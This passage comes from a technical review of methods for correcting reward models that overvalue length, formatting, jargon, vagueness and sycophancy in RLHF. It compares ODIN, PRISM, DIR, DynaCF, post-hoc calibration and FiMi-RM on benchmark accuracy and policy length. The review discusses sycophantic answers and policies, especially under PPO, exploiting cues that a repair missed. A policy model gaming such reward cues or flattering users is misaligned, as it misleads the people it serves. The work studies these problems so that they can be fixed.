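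There is a gap, though, in the paper's proof that artifacts cannot influence the preferences of a model trained on the added pairs. A model could check whether each answer fits the prompt and, if both do, pick the longer one. This rule matches every added label and gets about 60% of the original pairs right. The added pairs evidently discourage such a rule in practice, perhaps because they make the model better at reading the prompt. They help less with sycophancy, since whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt.

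### Adding the feature to losing answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted the five features they had measured with controlled rewrites. For each feature, they found Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed it. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, for example by padding the answer, and the researchers labelled the original winner as better than the rewrite. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and on ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, which kept the data from becoming too unusual.

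Average miscalibration, the rate at which reward models and human majorities disagreed, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Reward models and people also differed less in how often they chose the version with more of the feature, with the average gap falling from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

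For length, miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points. Because the human votes on length were so inconsistent, this figure may understate the repair.

For lists and sycophancy, miscalibration rose by 4.7 and 3.8 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the original models favored lists about as much as people did and favored sycophancy slightly less than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, which trains the model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. Adding the feature to the winning answer in half of the new pairs might avoid this.

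### A separate output for length

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the original data and gives the reward model two outputs. Both read the same internal features, and during training their sum has to predict the preferences:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

Extra terms in the loss train the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to. After training the reward model, developers discard the length output and use the quality output to train the policy.

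The length output is useful even though it is discarded. If raters favour longer answers, a model with one output has to include that preference in its score. In a model with two outputs, the length output can account for the preference, so the quality output can learn the rest.

Chen and colleagues trained policies against this score with PPO, and several other teams have since compared ODIN with their own methods. In Liu and colleagues' DPO experiment, ODIN cut the average answer from 2,416 characters to 1,559 and raised the length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 48.3%. The uncorrected win rate fell from 41.1% to 37.1%, so whether ODIN improved the policy depends on how useful the extra length was. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker effects, with ODIN shortening the answers of DPO policies by 4% for a Qwen model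 and 20% for a Gemma model.

### Penalising several features at once

PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, works with a list of suspected shortcuts $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$. It adds two terms to the usual loss, where $\Delta r$ is the winner's score minus the loser's:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_{j}\text{corr}(r,\phi_j)^2$$

$K$ measures how similar the two answers are in the listed features. It is 1 if they match exactly and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Subtracting $K$ trains the model to leave a wider gap between the scores when the answers have similar length and tone, because a shortcut cannot explain the preference there. The last term penalises any correlation between the scores and the listed features within a batch.

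The first of these changes can have only a small effect. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, so when a pair has equal scores, the change raises the pair's influence on the next update from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the combined effect.

The resulting reward model had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers. But on the hard RM-Bench pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, it was right only 46.9% of the time, which is below chance. Another reward model of the same size, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scored 53.0%, though it had different training data. Formatting was not on PRISM's list, which may explain part of the low accuracy. A reward model can have little correlation with the listed features and still choose the wrong answer when style and quality conflict.

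Ye and colleagues also used their reward model for best-of-8 and DPO. In both cases, the policies beat GPT-4 more often than those from ordinary training, RRM or ODIN, and their answers were of moderate length.

### Hiding length from the reward model

A correlation penalty can miss curved relationships, for example if scores rise with length up to a point and then fall. Li and colleagues, whose Skywork-trained reward model favoured length although the winning answers were shorter on average, used mutual information instead. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their method, DIR, aims for

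$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\,x,y,\bar y)\;-\;\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\,b)$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers and $b$ records whether the winner is the longer one. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training already increases the first term. For the second, a small classifier looks at the difference between the two answers' internal features and guesses which answer is longer. In each training step, the classifier improves its guess and the reward model then adjusts its features to make guessing harder, while still learning to predict the preferences.

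This lowered the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest among the methods Li and colleagues compared. Length still explained 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%.

The policy results look better. A Llama policy trained with PPO against the DIR reward model averaged 679 tokens per answer on Arena-Hard, compared with 754 for the baseline, and an AI judge preferred its answers 54.3% of the time. Its average score on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.8 to 66.2, but about three quarters of that gain came from a single trivia test, on which most of the other reward models also produced large gains.

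DIR did much better on a planted cue. Li and colleagues added a few pairs with identical content and labeled the bold or list-formatted version as better. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR, these rates fell to 51.2% and 52%.

The difference may arise partly because the classifier only has to predict which answer is longer, so the reward model can keep finer information about length. It may also arise because length often carries information about quality in real answers, whereas formatting carried none in the planted pairs. In that case, a method that preserves the ability to predict preferences should leave some of the correlation in place.

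### Giving less weight to doubtful pairs

DynaCF, from the Liu and colleagues who used simple rules to strip filler, formatting or tone from winning answers, makes use of those edits during training. Let $m$ be the winner's lead over the loser in score, and $m'$ its lead after such an edit. The sensitivity of a pair and its weight in training are

$$s = \text{mean}\,|m-m'| + \mu\cdot(\text{share of edits that reverse the ranking}), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

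If removing the filler cuts a winner's lead from 1.2 points to 0.8, the pair has a sensitivity of 0.4 and gets 60% of its usual weight. The reward model doesn't train on the edited answers. Developers must choose which surface features the rules remove, without having to specify which ones the reward model relies on.

Accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on the easy pairs, where style and quality agree, hardly changed.

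The method's effect on accuracy depended on when sensitivity was measured. With ordinary training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 69.0%. When the researchers measured sensitivity once, before training, and kept the pairs' weights fixed, accuracy fell to 66.4%. Measuring once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and updating the weights throughout training gave 73.1%. So the same pair can be harmless at one stage and misleading at another, depending on what the model has learned to rely on. This fits the shortcut account better than the idea that certain pairs are bad data.

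### Subtracting a curve from the scores

The simplest remedies leave the reward model as it is. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They score a large collection of answers, fit a smooth curve $\hat f$ of score against length, and subtract it:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat f\big(\text{length}(y)\big)$$

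The method finds the height of the curve at 900 characters by fitting a straight line to the scores of answers near that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight and outliers less. Suppose an answer of 900 characters scores 2.0 and the curve there is at 1.5, while an answer of 400 characters scores 1.2 and the curve is at 0.5. Subtracting the curve gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter answer now scores higher. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

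The method assumes that quality does not depend on length. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes some real quality, and subtracting the curve removes it. In the worked example with a very noisy estimate of quality, this correction would lower the share of pairs ranked correctly from 62% to 57%. Huang and colleagues therefore allow users to subtract only part of the curve.

Accuracy mostly rose on real benchmarks. Across 33 reward models, the average gain on RewardBench was 3.1 points and the largest was 9.2. Five models became less accurate, but none by much more than a point. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

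Huang and colleagues also had eight reward models rank 184 language models by the quality of their answers, and compared these rankings with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Correcting the scores for length brought all eight rankings closer to an early version of the human ranking, and six of them closer to a later version with more models. This is strong evidence that the reward models favoured length too much, because neither version of the human ranking had been adjusted for length. If people like longer answers, the correction should have reduced agreement, unless the original scores overstated that preference.

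To train policies with DPO, they chose the pairs using the corrected scores. The table shows two of their four combinations, both with the reward model FsfairX. The simple penalty deducts 0.001 points per character.

| Scores used for DPO | Llama: win rate | Llama: characters | Gemma: win rate | Gemma: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
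| Simple penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Fitted curve | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

The win rates are corrected for length. The simple penalty produced most of the improvement, although the right size for it depends on the scale of a model's scores. Gemma's answers still got longer when the fitted curve was used, perhaps because DPO's sum over tokens favours longer answers even when the labels don't.

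### Fitting the curve and retraining

Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, combines a fitted curve with further training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. Next, they train the reward model further, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. They alternate between training the network and the reward model, eight steps each, so that the network can adjust to changes in the reward model.

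The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly. A fixed deduction per token cannot fit both parts of this curve. A Qwen policy trained with DPO on FiMi-RM's labels gave answers averaging 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The Gemma policy's average answer length fell from 267 tokens to 189, and its win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%.

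Zhao and colleagues accept that zero correlation with length may be the wrong target, since people often like detail and sometimes ask for it.

### Removing a direction

The linear edit from *One Bias After Another* also works on a trained reward model, but it changes the model's internal features instead of its score. Finding and removing the direction in those features that represents length takes few labelled examples and no retraining. To correct several biases together, the researchers make their directions orthogonal and remove them all.

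The edit erases the information about padding, so it works whichever way the model is biased. It reduced both DeBERTa's preference for padded solutions and the newer models' bias against them. A length penalty would have made the newer models' bias worse.

### Accuracy before and after

The table summarises how each method did as a judge. The accuracy figures come from different models and benchmarks, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

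| Method | Must developers name the shortcut? | Policies trained with it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | No | DPO | RewardBench: 80.6% → 84.2% |
| Rewritten losers | Yes | None | RewardBench: about the same |
| ODIN | Yes | PPO and DPO | Held-out pairs: 70.1% → 70.1% (Qwen), 66.4% → 67.8% (Gemma) |
| PRISM | Yes, as a list | DPO | RewardBench: 84.7% → 87.8% |
| DIR | Yes | PPO and DPO | RM-Bench: 67.3% → 68.4% |
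| DynaCF | Only the surface features to edit | None | RewardBench: 83.2% → 85.5% (4B), 86.9% → 87.5% (8B) |
| Fitted curve | Yes | DPO | RewardBench: average gain of 3.1 points |
| FiMi-RM | Yes | DPO | Held-out pairs: 70.1% → 69.8% (Qwen), 66.4% → 67.3% (Gemma) |
| Direction removal | Yes | None | RewardBench 2: no significant loss |

A reward model's average accuracy can improve even when its accuracy on some tasks falls. RRM's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, so there was less to gain.

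Most of the policy tests were also fairly undemanding. In DPO, the reward model labels a fixed set of answers and never scores the policy's new answers. A policy trained with PPO has far more opportunity to find a cue that the repair missed.

### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

If reward models had been making the best use of length, removing it should have made them less accurate, so the table seems to favour the idea that they relied on it too much. But a benchmark such as RewardBench differs from the training data, and length may be a less useful cue there. Held-out pairs from the same source as the training data are a fairer test, because length predicts the winner as well in those pairs as it did in training. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on conversations in which the longer answer won 58% of the time.

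| Held-out pairs | Qwen: ordinary | Qwen: FiMi-RM | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer won | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Shorter answer won | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| All | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The ordinary Gemma model did worse than chance when the shorter answer had won. FiMi-RM removed most of the gap in accuracy between pairs won by the shorter answer and pairs won by the longer one, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. This is good evidence that the original models relied on length more than their data justified, although the retraining may also have improved their assessment of content.

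A reward model could still rely too much on length for several reasons, including simplicity bias and a preference inherited from the underlying chat model. FiMi-RM would correct the reliance in either case, just as a length penalty shortens a policy's answers whether they grew because of the reward model or the training algorithm. DIR reduced the correlation with length even though its training data had no surplus of long winning answers on average, so it worked where the usual explanation, that the data favors long answers, does not apply.

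Some of the accuracy gains may have little to do with the shortcut that a method targets. PRISM's features include a GPT-4o rating of helpfulness, which is one of the things a reward model is supposed to measure. If every feature contributed to the penalty, PRISM became more accurate even though training discouraged it from tracking helpfulness. DynaCF reduces a pair's weight according to the absolute change in score, which tends to grow as scores spread out during training. It may therefore help partly by slowing training, as a lower learning rate would.

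In another DIR experiment, Li and colleagues trained reward models on data with a planted sycophantic phrase. Hiding length from the model lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.48 to 0.42 and raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 67.3% to 68.4%. Hiding both length and the phrase raised accuracy to 70.0%, but the correlation with length went back up to 0.44. The more accurate of these two models tracked length more closely, so the remaining correlation is a poor measure of how much damage length bias still does.

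A useful control would apply the same penalty to a feature that the reward model can detect but that is unrelated to preference, such as whether an answer begins with a vowel. If accuracy rose as much as it does when the penalty targets length, the gain would come from the extra constraint on training. The case for a shortcut would be much stronger if accuracy rose only when the penalty targeted length.
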